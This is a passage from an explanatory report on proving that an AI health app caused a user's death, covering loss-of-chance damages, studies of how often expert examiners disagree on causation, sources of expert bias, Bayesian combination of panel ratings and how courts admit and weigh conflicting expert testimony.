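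One reason for judging claimants more strictly may be that they can usually testify about what they would have done. Here the user is dead, but the doctor can testify. The doctor also has a motive to say that a correct report would have prompted an examination, since that makes the app look more responsible for the death. An examiner should therefore check what the doctor did after similar reports about other patients.

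### Objections to paying in proportion

Maryland's highest court has correctly objected that partial damages give every claimant the wrong amount. On examiner B's figures, 80 of every 100 users with this tumour and this delay die, 25 of them because of the delay. The all-or-nothing rule gives all 80 families nothing, which is correct for 55 of them. Paying in proportion to the probability of causation gives each family $312,500, which is too much for those 55 and too little for the other 25.

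Supporters of proportional payment reply that counting mistakes is the wrong way to compare the rules. Under the all-or-nothing rule, 25 families each lose $1,000,000 and the developer keeps all of it. Under the proportional rule, the developer pays for exactly the harm it did, even though some of the money goes to families it did not harm. This reply is convincing only if nobody could have told which families the developer harmed. Simons says that a patient who can prove, for instance, that her genetic condition made the cancer curable should receive full damages, and that a defendant who can prove the reverse should pay nothing. An examiner should therefore check all the available evidence about the individual before giving the court a percentage.

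One objection to proportional payment is that the percentages may be unreliable. Simons warns that courts may rely on the survival figures that are easiest to find even when others would fit the patient better. Judges can also differ widely. In *Coudert Brothers v Normans Bay* (2004), an English dispute over a failed bid for shares in a Russian company, the trial judge put the lost chance at 70% and the Court of Appeal reduced it to 40%. But the all-or-nothing rule has the same problem, since the judge must still decide whether the figure is above or below one half. An error of two percentage points changes a proportional award only slightly, but near the threshold it can decide whether the claimant receives everything or nothing under the all-or-nothing rule. Proportional payment is harder to defend when the probability is very low, because a small error in the statistics could then account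 for the entire award.

Critics also fear more claims. The Supreme Court of Texas rejected loss of chance partly because it saw no reason why doctors should pay for possible harm when other careless people do not. If courts applied the rule everywhere, almost any careless act could lead to a claim, because it might have reduced somebody's chances. Simons gives the example of a teenager who runs at full speed across an over-waxed supermarket floor and falls. The wax might have contributed to the fall, but no study could measure how much. He would limit the rule to recurring situations in which claimants can rarely prove causation and reliable statistics exist.

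The rule's effect on behaviour is the main argument for it and one of the main arguments against it. A doctor whose patients mostly have less than an even chance of survival knows that, under the all-or-nothing rule, their families will almost never win. Families will also almost never win over an app whose mistakes mostly affect people with poor prospects. In the following table, the app makes its error with 100 users like the one in the missed-lump case, and every bereaved family sues.

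| Whose figures are right | Harm the delay caused | Paid under all or nothing | Paid under subtraction | Paid by probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | $60 million | $80 million | $48 million | $60 million |
| Examiner B | $25 million | $0 | $20 million | $25 million |
| Examiner C | $5 million | $0 | $4 million | $5 million |

Only the last column matches the harm in every row. The usual American mixture can make defendants overpay overall, because they pay in full for the strong claims and in part for the weak ones. If 100 users had tumours like those A describes and another 100 had tumours like those B describes, the developer would pay $100 million for $85 million of harm. Simons and Pressman both point out that a consistent rule would also reduce awards when causation is more likely than not, so the family would receive $750,000 on A's figures instead of $1,000,000.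 According to Simons, no court has officially adopted such a rule.

These totals assume that people respond sensibly to the prospect of paying. In *Crosby v. United States* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska noted the criticism that loss of chance encourages doctors to order tests to protect themselves instead of using their medical judgment. Hu cites a 2021 survey in which 31% of Chinese doctors said they would avoid high-risk patients to prevent conflict. The survey does not show that partial liability was the reason, since doctors may fear disputes under any rule. A developer could similarly protect itself by having its app send every user with a minor symptom to a doctor. This would be good advice for a new lump, but it would waste a lot of doctors' time if the app gave it for every headache.

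### Whether the rule would reach an AI health app

In April 2026, Pressman described the American loss-of-chance rule as limited to medical malpractice. In a state that accepts the rule, the family could therefore use it to claim $250,000 from the doctor on B's figures, if the doctor was negligent. To recover anything from the developer on the same figures, the family would have to persuade the court to extend the rule to a product. None of the rulings described here concerned an AI system, so the family could argue only by analogy.

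In an earlier product case, *Marder v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1986), the evidence was that a contraceptive device had raised the risk of pelvic inflammatory disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. The risk had not doubled, the court did not use loss of chance, and a woman who had developed the disease received nothing. Pressman thinks she should have received partial damages, and that courts should apply the same rule to every kind of tort.

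Subtracting would have given her between 0.9% and 2.7% of full damages, while dividing would have given her between 23% and 47%, the probability of causation. Many of the harms attributed to chatbots, such as psychosis, are also rare. If a court extended loss of chance to them and kept subtraction, it would award claimants almost nothing.

Simons's two conditions are a reasonable test for a health app, though he does not say whether the rule should go beyond medicine. Late diagnosis is a recurring problem in which many patients could never prove causation. Cancer studies supply the survival statistics, but there is much weaker evidence on whether the user would have acted on a better answer. Simons notes the same difficulty with missing product warnings, where reliable statistics do not exist. Many American courts deal with it by presuming that the person would have followed a proper warning.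 On A's figures, the family would receive $750,000 if a court made that presumption about the user, assumed that the doctor would have acted too, and awarded damages in proportion to the probability of causation.

Apps may eventually make the presumption less necessary, because a developer, unlike the maker of a printed label, could measure how many users book an appointment after a warning. But the developer would hold those figures and would have little reason to volunteer them if they helped the family.

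In England, *Gregg* is an obstacle to a claim for a lost chance of survival, whether the defendant is a doctor or a developer. But English courts do compensate for lost financial chances, and have long done so for clients whose solicitors missed the deadline for starting a lawsuit, even when the client might have lost the case. If a law firm left the filing to an AI agent that missed the deadline, the client could make the same claim against the firm.

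## How much expert examiners disagree, and how to combine their opinions

In the missed-lump case, the family may receive full compensation or none, depending on which examiner the court believes. Medical researchers have measured how common such disagreement is by giving many doctors the same cases. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) asked 30 American and Canadian doctors to read 319 reports about patients who had got worse after leaving hospital. The doctors judged whether medical care had caused each poor outcome, on a six-point scale from earlier large studies.

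1. No evidence that care caused the outcome
2. Slight evidence
3. Less likely than not, but a close call
4. More likely than not, but a close call
5. Strong evidence
6. Virtually certain evidence

A score of 4 or more counted as a finding that care was the cause, which roughly matches the balance of probabilities.

The doctors blamed care in 39.7% of their ratings, but one doctor did so in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. All 30 agreed in only seven cases, and in each of those they blamed the illness. At most 28 doctors blamed care in any one case.

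Raw agreement makes examiners look more consistent than they are, because two people who guess will often agree by luck. Suppose two doctors each blame care in 40% of cases, at random. They will both blame it in 16% of cases and both clear it in 36%, so they will agree 52% of the time. Kappa measures how far they get beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

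The median kappa across all pairs of doctors was 0.26. Two doctors who each blame care 40% of the time would then agree on about 64% of cases, compared with 52% by chance. The best pair reached 0.62, and the worst did slightly worse than chance, at −0.07. *Medical Accident Investigation System of Japan in Malpractice Litigation* sets out the conventional labels, which class 0.26 as "fair" agreement, though that seems generous.

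Forster and colleagues found no detectable link between the disagreement and the doctors' country, years since graduation, or experience of reviewing cases or being involved in lawsuits. The doctors had all received the same training for the task, but they worked at different institutions and could not compare notes. This may be why they agreed less than reviewers in earlier studies.

### Causation, negligence and preventability

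Several well-known studies of disagreement among medical experts measured disagreement about the quality of care, not about causation. In *Poor agreement among expert witnesses in bile duct injury malpractice litigation* (2008), thirteen surgeons read the complete medical histories from ten closed lawsuits over injuries during gallbladder operations and judged whether the care had been negligent. There was little doubt that the operation had caused the injury. The surgeons all agreed in one case, but in seven of the others, at most about half of them supported any one answer. Posner, Caplan and Cheney (1996) asked 30 anaesthetists to review 103 malpractice claims, and found a kappa of 0.37 for their agreement on whether the care had been appropriate.

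Researchers at the University of North Carolina also tested a question of negligence, according to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*. They gave 31 radiologists six CT scans to read as they would on an ordinary emergency shift. One scan came from a lawsuit, but the radiologists did not know which. Four paid experts in that lawsuit had reported a fractured vertebra and a gap between two vertebrae that was one millimetre too wide. None of the 31 radiologists saw either. The paid experts could still have been right about the spine, since later scans had confirmed an injury there. The test is better evidence that a competent radiologist would have missed the injury, which is a defence to negligence whether or not the miss harmed the patient.

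People tend to agree more about whether harm occurred than about whether someone could have prevented it, even when the same people judge both. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch hospital committee re-examined the records of 50 patients who had died, without access to its earlier conclusions. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.64 for whether care had harmed the patient and 0.32 for whether the harm was potentially preventable. The committee first called 17 harms preventable, then called seven of them unpreventable the second time. When a different specialist presented the case in the second round, kappa for preventability fell to 0.03, but this figure comes from only 19 records. Klein and colleagues attribute the disagreement about preventability to the lack of an agreed definition of "preventable".

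The pattern does not hold across studies. Woo, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, had a pharmacist and a doctor review 1,356 harmful drug events. The two reviewers' kappa for preventability was 0.53 to 0.55, about double the kappa for causation among Forster's doctors. The studies differed in their reviewers, training and mix of cases, so a kappa from one cannot be applied to another kind of case. All of these figures are a poor basis for predicting how well examiners would agree about a health app.

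The wording of a scale can also mix up causation and negligence. In a later Canadian version of the six-point scale, doctors rate whether an outcome was due to "treatment and/or suboptimal medical care". A doctor who thinks good treatment caused a known side effect could reasonably give a high score, and so could a doctor who thinks the treatment was poor. In the missed-lump case, an examiner using a similar form might give the app a high score because its answer was so bad, without deciding whether a better answer would have saved the user.

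### What researchers have measured for AI

Nobody appears to have published a study of how often examiners agree that an AI system caused a particular person's harm. The closest studies are those in which people sort AI incidents into categories. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Two team members independently coded the type of harm and the main way the system had failed. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was 0.73 for harm and 0.67 for failure, using a measure similar to kappa. By the usual convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

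These figures are much higher than Forster's, but the coders had an easier task. Jiao and colleagues included an incident only if AI was "materially involved", so someone had already decided the basic causal question before coding began. They also state that their pairs of harms and failures record association, not causation. In one incident, a weapons detector at an American high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team coded the main failure as unreliability in the system, and noted separately that no human had checked the alarm before the police responded. An examiner in a lawsuit would also have to say what difference each of those made, which the coding leaves out.

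Other researchers also settle the causal question early. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether an AI system's development, use or malfunction contributed to the harm, and keeps only the reports where it did. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), two people judged whether the nearest source of each harm was human or technical, and discussed the cases until they agreed on all of them. Where facts were missing, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot had convinced a user to have their dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake that had caused significant harm. This approach may be reasonable for mapping risks, but it isn't enough to prove that an AI system caused a harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, treats some uncertainty about incidents,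 including their causes, as unavoidable and suggests ways to record it.

Engineers have come closer to measuring agreement about causation, though for failed tasks, not injured people. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked three experts to find the step at which teams of AI agents had gone wrong in 184 failures. Under the but-for test they used, a step was decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Where several steps qualified, the experts chose the earliest. This took them 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their answers.

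*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later re-examined 29 of these failures and judged the official answer uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, one agent had given a bad instruction and another had carried it out badly. In seven, there was no clear error that *DoVer* could find at the step the experts had named. Some cases had more than one of these problems. *DoVer* proposed testing each suspected step by correcting it and re-running the system from there. In its experiments, this confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspicions. Several different corrections could sometimes rescue the same failed task, so two examiners who name different steps may both be right.

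Agreement can be very high when the categories are few and the rules are clear. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 service outages into four kinds of root cause, such as infrastructure failure. When they relabelled 31 of the outages using a shared rulebook, kappa was 0.89. However, outages leave technical traces, and classifying them doesn't require estimating how a patient would have fared with earlier treatment.

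### Why examiners disagree

Two examiners may disagree because they read different records. The developer's examiner might have the app's full logs, while the family's has only screenshots from the user's phone. They may also have chosen different baselines. For example, one may ask whether the harm would have happened without the app, and the other whether it would have happened with a sound version of the app.

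Examiners who agree about the probability can also disagree about how high it has to be to establish causation. On the six-point scale, A might give the delay a 5, B a 3 and C a 2. With a cut-off of 4, only A counts the delay as the cause of death. According to *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, two of six studies that used such a scale counted any score of 2 or more. With that cut-off, all three examiners would count the delay as the cause.

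Disagreements are harder to resolve when they come from examiners' background theories. Two psychiatrists might read the same log of a man's conversations with a chatbot before he became psychotic. One believes that psychosis comes from a vulnerability that would have shown itself anyway, and that the chatbot only supplied the subject of his delusions. The other believes that months of agreement from a chatbot can push a vulnerable person into illness. Neither will persuade the other by pointing to the log, because they disagree about what causes psychosis.

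Knowing how a case ended can affect an examiner's judgement of what came before. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors marked the diagnostic decisions in six short case descriptions. Each description had two versions that differed only in a last sentence saying whether the patient did well or badly. The same decisions got an average mark of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. The surgeons in the bile duct study were also more likely to find negligence in some cases where the patient had died.

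Those are judgements about quality. An examiner of causation has to know the outcome, but can still use it wrongly. On A's figures, 20 in 100 users with this tumour would die even with prompt treatment, and 80 in 100 die after a delay, so 25% of those who die after a delay would have died anyway. The formula for the probability of causation already allows for the user's death by dividing by 80, which gives (80 − 20) / 80 = 75%. An examiner might reason that the tumour must have been aggressive because the user died, and so put 25% into the formula instead of 20%. This counts the death twice and gives (80 − 25) / 80, or about 69%.

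### Loyalty to the side that pays

The best evidence that loyalty affects experts' opinions is the experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations on one measure. With a gap that large, the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the gap was much wider on the more subjective of the two scoring tools.

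In real lawsuits, the parties can also choose experts who already lean their way, and *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* says that field studies cannot separate the effect of this choice from the effect of being hired. Figures on black lung, a disease that coal miners get from dust, suggest that both occur. Researchers analysed 63,780 readings of chest X-rays by 264 doctors in miners' compensation claims. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that doctors whom an employer had ever hired found no disease in 84.8% of readings, compared with 63.2% for doctors hired by the US Department of Labor and 51.3% for those hired by miners. According to MDedge, employers' doctors found no disease in 90.2% of their readings for coal companies, but in 77.2% of their readings for the Department of Labor. The choice of doctor cannot explain that difference, although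 the doctors may have seen different X-rays for each client. UIC Today's *Study reveals bias among doctors who classify X-rays* says that no objective standard exists for reading these X-rays, so the figures do not show which side's doctors were more accurate.

The gap was even wider in an American study of asbestos claims. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) reports that the claimants' doctors had found possible asbestos damage in 95.9% of 492 X-rays, while six independent doctors found abnormalities in 4.5%. The 95.9% is less surprising given that, as AuntMinnie's *Part I* explains, the researchers had collected X-rays that the claimants' doctors had called positive. But the 4.5% is hard to explain without some kind of bias. These doctors were deciding whether a disease was present, which is usually easier than deciding what caused it.

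More structure did not clearly help in two other studies, although Murrie's experts differed less on the more standardised tool. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 psychologists and psychology students assess a child's statement for the defence, for a lawyer supporting the prosecution, or for the court. Half of them had to compare every piece of evidence with every hypothesis in a grid. Who hired them affected which evidence they emphasised but not their final ratings of the statement, and the grid made no significant difference to either. Woo's reviewers agreed no better with a detailed list of yes-or-no questions, somewhat like the scales for judging drug reactions, than with their own idea of best practice, and they found the list too rigid.

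### Finding out which of these is at work

A court or agency can check for these sources one at a time.

| Possible source | What to do | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Different records | Give every examiner the same complete file | The opinions move together |
| Different baselines | Have each examiner answer the other's exact question | They give the same answer to the same question |
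| Different thresholds | Ask for a probability instead of a yes or no | The probabilities are close although the verdicts differ |
| Different background theories | Ask for each intermediate estimate and the evidence for it | One estimate accounts for most of the gap |
| Knowledge of the outcome | Give new examiners the file as it stood before the harm | They judge the same decisions or risks differently |
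| Loyalty to the hiring side | Give new examiners the full file without naming the client | Their opinions gather well away from one side's examiner |

The checks near the top should come first because they are cheap and need only the original examiners. They depend on examiners explaining their reasoning in their reports. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* checked the experts' evidence in one Australian case for eight kinds of information. One biologist supplied all eight, but a neuropathologist's report contained only an opinion and some support for it. A reader of that report would be unable to tell where a colleague with a different opinion had disagreed.

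In the missed-lump case, the examiners' probabilities differ only for survival with prompt treatment, so neither the threshold nor the baseline explains the gap. If they have also all read the same file, the next step is to ask each examiner which studies that figure came from. Examiner A may have used figures for small tumours, and examiner C figures for tumours that had already spread. A pathologist might be able to determine which kind the patient had.

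If the family hired A and the developer hired C, a blind test is worth the expense. New cancer specialists could estimate the user's chances of survival with prompt treatment from everything known about the tumour when the user first consulted the app, without being told about the death, the lawsuit or who hired them. If their estimates clustered around 45%, both A and C would need to explain why theirs differed.

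### Combining ratings with Bayes' rule

Some disagreement usually remains, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give a split panel's opinions. Forster and colleagues treated each doctor as a diagnostic test. They estimated that an average doctor recognised 64% of the harms that care had caused (the sensitivity) and wrongly blamed care for 17% of the harms it had not caused (a specificity of 83%). They put the base rate, the share of harms that care had caused, at 46.4%.

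Bayes' rule combines these figures. Take 1,000 cases, of which care caused 464 and did not cause 536, and suppose three doctors judge each case independently. All three will blame care in this many of each group:

464 × 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 121.6

536 × 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 2.6

So when all three blame care, they are right in 121.6 of 124.2 cases, or about 98%. If two blame care and one does not, there are three ways to choose the dissenter:

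464 × 3 × 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.36 ≈ 205

536 × 3 × 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.83 ≈ 39

The majority is right in 205 of 244 cases, or about 84%. The table compares these results with those for equally accurate doctors at a base rate of 10%.

| Doctors who blame care | Probability that care was the cause, base rate 46.4% | Probability that care was the cause, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% | 41% |
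| 1 of 3 | 38% | 7% |
| None | 7% | 1% |

At the lower base rate, a two-to-one majority for blame is wrong more often than it is right, because innocent cases are so common that even a small rate of false blame produces many wrong majorities. A base rate near 10% is realistic. In a Canadian study that began by asking patients whether they had any new or worse symptoms, reviewers attributed only 7.9% of the problems to the patients' care.

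The base rate, meaning the share of cases in which the app caused the harm, depends on how cases reach the panel. If a developer sends the panel every complaint from a user who fell ill, the app may have made no difference in most of them. If it sends only cases in which the logs contain a harmful answer and the user acted on it, the base rate will be higher. Two equally accurate panels could therefore deserve quite different degrees of trust, so readers of a report need to know how the cases were selected as well as how the panel voted. For AI harms, nobody has yet measured either the base rates or the accuracy of examiners.

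On Forster's figures, one vote in three would give the missed-lump family a probability of 38%. This is only an illustration, since Forster's doctors weren't judging delayed cancer diagnoses. Counting votes also treats B and C alike because both said no, although B's probability of causation is five times C's. When examiners have given probabilities, a panel should use them. The simple average of 75%, 31.25% and 6.25% is 37.5%, which is close to 38% only by coincidence. An average is a fair summary if no examiner has better evidence than the others. If only A has seen the pathology slides, the average is probably worse than A's opinion alone.

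### Shared errors

The calculation assumes that the doctors make their mistakes independently, but they read the same record and learned from the same textbooks. Suppose that in 10% of the cases where care was not to blame, a misleading entry in the record leads every doctor to blame care. In the other 90%, their mistakes are independent, and each doctor's overall error rate is still 17%. All three doctors now wrongly blame care in about 54 of the 536 cases where it was not to blame, up from about three. A unanimous verdict against care is therefore right only 69% of the time, down from 98%. At a base rate of 10%, it is right only 22% of the time. Adding doctors who read the same record would not help with those 54 cases.

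Forster's results for the full panel depend heavily on the assumption that the doctors' errors are independent. In the model, if 14 of the 30 doctors blame care, the probability that care was responsible is above 99%, even though most of the panel disagrees. The arithmetic is correct, because about five doctors would blame care by mistake if it was not responsible and about 19 would blame it correctly if it was, so 14 votes fit much better with care being responsible. But the probability is 16% with 11 votes and 93% with 13. It is hard to believe that two more opinions out of 30 should raise the probability that much, and they would raise it less if the doctors tended to make the same mistakes.

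A deeper problem with the 64% and the 83% is that Forster and colleagues had no independent way of knowing which harms care had caused. They used a latent class model, a statistical method that assumes two hidden kinds of case and finds the base rate and error rates that best fit the pattern of votes. The model therefore measures each doctor's accuracy against a "truth" estimated from the doctors' own ratings. If nearly all of them wrongly believed that a nine-month delay never matters for a certain tumour, the model would treat their belief as correct and count the few who disagreed as wrong. Forster and colleagues also doubt that cases fall into two kinds, because care may contribute to an outcome in varying degrees.

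With AI, investigators can insert a known fault into a test system, as Du and Chen did, and see whether examiners find it. This would directly measure examiners' accuracy about what the system did, but not about how a tumour would have responded to earlier treatment.

AI examiners need the same test. *ReCast* (2026) used three language models from different companies to look for the step that caused each of 1,496 failures by AI agents. All three models agreed in 766 cases, two agreed in 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384. Models trained on much the same text may well share errors. Du and Chen tested models on accidents that no agent had caused, and a panel of those models would have been unanimous and wrong each time.

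### What discussion does to a panel

Examiners usually agree more after they discuss their cases. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues, 2016) reports the Canadian study that found the 7.9% rate. Three doctors shared 369 cases, with two of them independently rating each case. Kappa for the three pairs of doctors was 0.14, 0.30 and 0.33. After the doctors met to discuss the cases they disagreed on and rated them again, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.76. The two raters still disagreed on 30 cases, which the third doctor decided.

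Other studies with small samples also found higher agreement after discussion. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, kappa on 35 medical records was 0.59 before discussion, and the reviewers agreed on all 35 afterwards. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two people classified language models' errors. They agreed on 50% of cases in one set and 71% in another before meeting to align their definitions, and on 83% to 88% afterwards.

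The higher figures could mean that discussion corrected mistakes; for example, one doctor may have overlooked a laboratory result that the other had seen. They could also mean that the less confident doctor gave way, or that the pair settled on a private rule for doubtful cases. Okoniewska and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because they had no correct answers to compare with.

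If discussion brings examiners closer to the truth, two pairs who discuss the same case separately should move closer to each other. Klein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that tested this. Thirteen doctors judged, first alone and then in pairs, whether care had caused dangerous laboratory results in hospital patients. After discussion, a measure of agreement similar to kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between different pairs. Most of the improvement therefore came from partners conforming to each other, and the judgment about a patient still depended heavily on which pair reviewed the case.

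Klein and colleagues hoped that a committee would do better than a pair, and the kappa of 0.64 for harm is encouraging. But mostly the same people sat on the committee both times, so its consistency may partly reflect their shared habits. Having a committee with different members repeat the review would be a stronger test.

### A procedure for a panel

Discussion is still worthwhile because it is how examiners find out that one of them has missed a page. The panel needs to record each member's opinion before the discussion and avoid treating agreement as the goal, as in the following procedure.

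1. Choose at least three examiners whom neither side has hired. (Some courts can appoint an examiner themselves, but one examiner cannot show how much opinions vary.) On Forster's figures, three unanimous votes are the minimum for 95% confidence, and if one of the three dissents, a fourth examiner would have to join the majority to reach it.
2. Try the examiners on practice cases first. For the part of the case that concerns the AI system, use test systems with known faults.
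3. Give everyone the same file and the same written question, which names the act complained of and the baseline. Leave out who is paying, and hold back the outcome until they have made any estimate that doesn't require it.
4. Have each examiner write down a probability, a likely range and the main reasons before speaking to the others. Keep questions about fault on a separate form.
5. Let them discuss the reasons, starting with facts that someone may have missed. The most senior examiner should speak last.
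6. Have each of them give a second probability in private, and explain any change. New evidence is a good reason to move. Being outnumbered is not.
7. Report both sets of figures, the method of combining them, the assumed base rate if there is one, and every dissent with its reasons.
8. Send a sample of cases to a second panel that has had no contact with the first, and publish how often the two agree.

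Zhang and colleagues instead had their three experts discuss doubtful cases until everyone was persuaded. This produces agreed answers but hides which ones were doubtful, and Ma and colleagues had to redo the work to find out. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends "principled abstention" when estimating how common AI harms are. If experts cannot reach a consensus, or their plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, the analyst reports that the evidence does not support an estimate. A panel on causation should have the same option, although a court that receives such a report must still decide the case, and the claimant will normally lose.

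For the missed-lump case, the panel might report that examiners A, B and C put the probability that the delay caused the death at 75%, 31% and 6% before discussion, and at 60%, 35% and 6% afterwards. A lowered their estimate because B pointed out a scan suggesting the tumour had begun to spread. C kept the same estimate, and wrote that no study of this type of tumour had found a benefit from treating it nine months earlier.

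## How courts decide between conflicting experts

A panel of examiners can report that it is split, but a court has to either dismiss the claim or order the developer to pay. Courts deal with conflicting experts in stages. A judge first excludes opinions that have no sound basis. Joint statements, joint questioning or a court's own expert can then narrow the disagreement. If the judge or jury still can't tell who is right, the side with the burden of proof loses.

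### Which opinions a court will hear

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. The party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions: it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*). The rule builds on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested a method and how often it gives wrong answers. According to the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules*, the rule-makers added the words "more likely than not" in December 2023 to correct widespread mistakes by courts.

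Those words apply to the expert's method, not to the conclusion. Examiner C in the missed-lump case puts the probability of causation at 6.25% but could still satisfy the rule with good survival statistics. An examiner who was certain that the app killed the user but couldn't explain why would not satisfy it.

California judges use a similar standard from a 2012 decision, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*. In *Social Media Cases* (2025), the Los Angeles County Superior Court explains that a judge should exclude an expert's opinion if it is speculative, relies on unsuitable material, or rests on reasons that the material does not support. The judge may not choose between competing opinions at this stage.

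In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), an appeal court held that an expert does not need a study that has already reached the same conclusion. A man had died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, after breathing diesel exhaust at work. An expert estimated that exposure like his would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that the exposure was more likely than not a cause of his illness. The trial judge excluded the opinion because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that particular cancer. The appeal court reversed the ruling because the first victims of a new hazard would otherwise lose simply because the research was unfinished. People who say a new AI product harmed them will often face the same lack of research.

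An opinion can be admissible and still be weak. Roughly 2% of American men develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma at some point, or 20,000 per million. Even if all 3,875 extra cancers were lymphomas, the usual formula would give a probability of causation of only about 16%:

3,875 / (20,000 + 3,875) ≈ 16%

The formula can understate the true probability, but the railway could reasonably have asked the expert how he got from there to "more likely than not".

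In the *Onglyza* litigation (2023), the appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who said a diabetes drug caused heart failure. He relied on one trial, admitted that its finding could have been due to chance, and left out other human studies that found no such link.

### The experts in the social media cases

In the *Social Media Cases*, young people and parents claim that the design of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube damaged users' mental health. The companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. She admitted ten, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reports that she barred them from discussing the companies' intentions.

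The companies' broadest argument was that no expert could separate the harm done by posts from the harm done by features such as endless scrolling. The distinction mattered because a US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Kuhl replied that experts on general causation only have to show that the features can cause harm, and that experts on specific causation and the jury would work out what had harmed each plaintiff. She compared this to a case in which an employee becomes depressed after an unlawful dismissal while also going through a divorce, and the jury has to decide how much of the depression the employer caused.

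Several of the experts had used the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that help scientists judge whether a statistical link is causal. The companies objected that these experts had grouped many disorders together. A federal judge had criticised experts for doing this in a case about whether acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy causes autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Kuhl considered that case different because its plaintiffs alleged only those two conditions, while the plaintiffs before her alleged a wide range of harm. An examiner therefore needs to know exactly which harm the claimant alleges before choosing which studies to combine.

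Kuhl excluded only one expert, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist with more than 18 years' experience who led a team treating young people for self-harm. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had appointed Rubaek to its own advisory board on suicide. But Rubaek had not reviewed the research systematically, and the plaintiffs could not point to a method that connected features such as notifications with self-harm. Kuhl thought that making this connection required expertise beyond that needed to diagnose one patient and say what had contributed to that patient's injury.

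By contrast, Kuhl admitted the psychologist Jean Twenge, who had published more than 30 papers on social media and teenage mental health, even though she had first learned of the Bradford Hill criteria from a blog post by another of the plaintiffs' experts. One study that Twenge discussed found a correlation of −0.056 between hours spent on social media and well-being, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in well-being. The researchers who ran the study thought the correlation was too small to matter, while Twenge counted it as support. Kuhl left it to the companies to raise such points in cross-examination.

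Judges apply the same scrutiny to defendants' experts. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge handling related claims excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts. In April, Kuhl allowed the jury to hear evidence of other possible causes, such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026).

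A court would probably let Examiners A, B and C all testify if each had worked from published cancer studies. The jury would then hear three very different probabilities, and the court would be no closer to knowing which was right.

### Joint statements and joint questioning

English judges can order the experts to meet before trial and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. In the missed-lump case, the statement might show that A and C disagree only about whether the tumour had already spread when the user first consulted the app, so the trial could focus on that question.

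The danger is that experts will split the difference. Halfway between A's 80% and C's 25% is a 52.5% chance of survival with prompt treatment, which looks fair to both sides. But the probability of causation would then be about 41%:

(80 − 47.5) / 80 ≈ 41%

The family would lose completely. If A and C disagree only about whether the tumour had spread, the compromise is also wrong whichever of them is right. English rules offer some protection, because an agreement between experts binds the parties only if the parties have agreed to be bound by it.

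Judges in England and Australia can also question opposing experts together, a practice known as "hot-tubbing". Each expert answers the same question and can respond directly to the others, so a judge can quickly find out that two experts have used different baselines. However, the method favours quick, confident experts. It also carries the same risk of conformity as a panel's discussion, so it is useful here too for experts to write down their estimates beforehand.

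### Whether a court's own expert settles the disagreement

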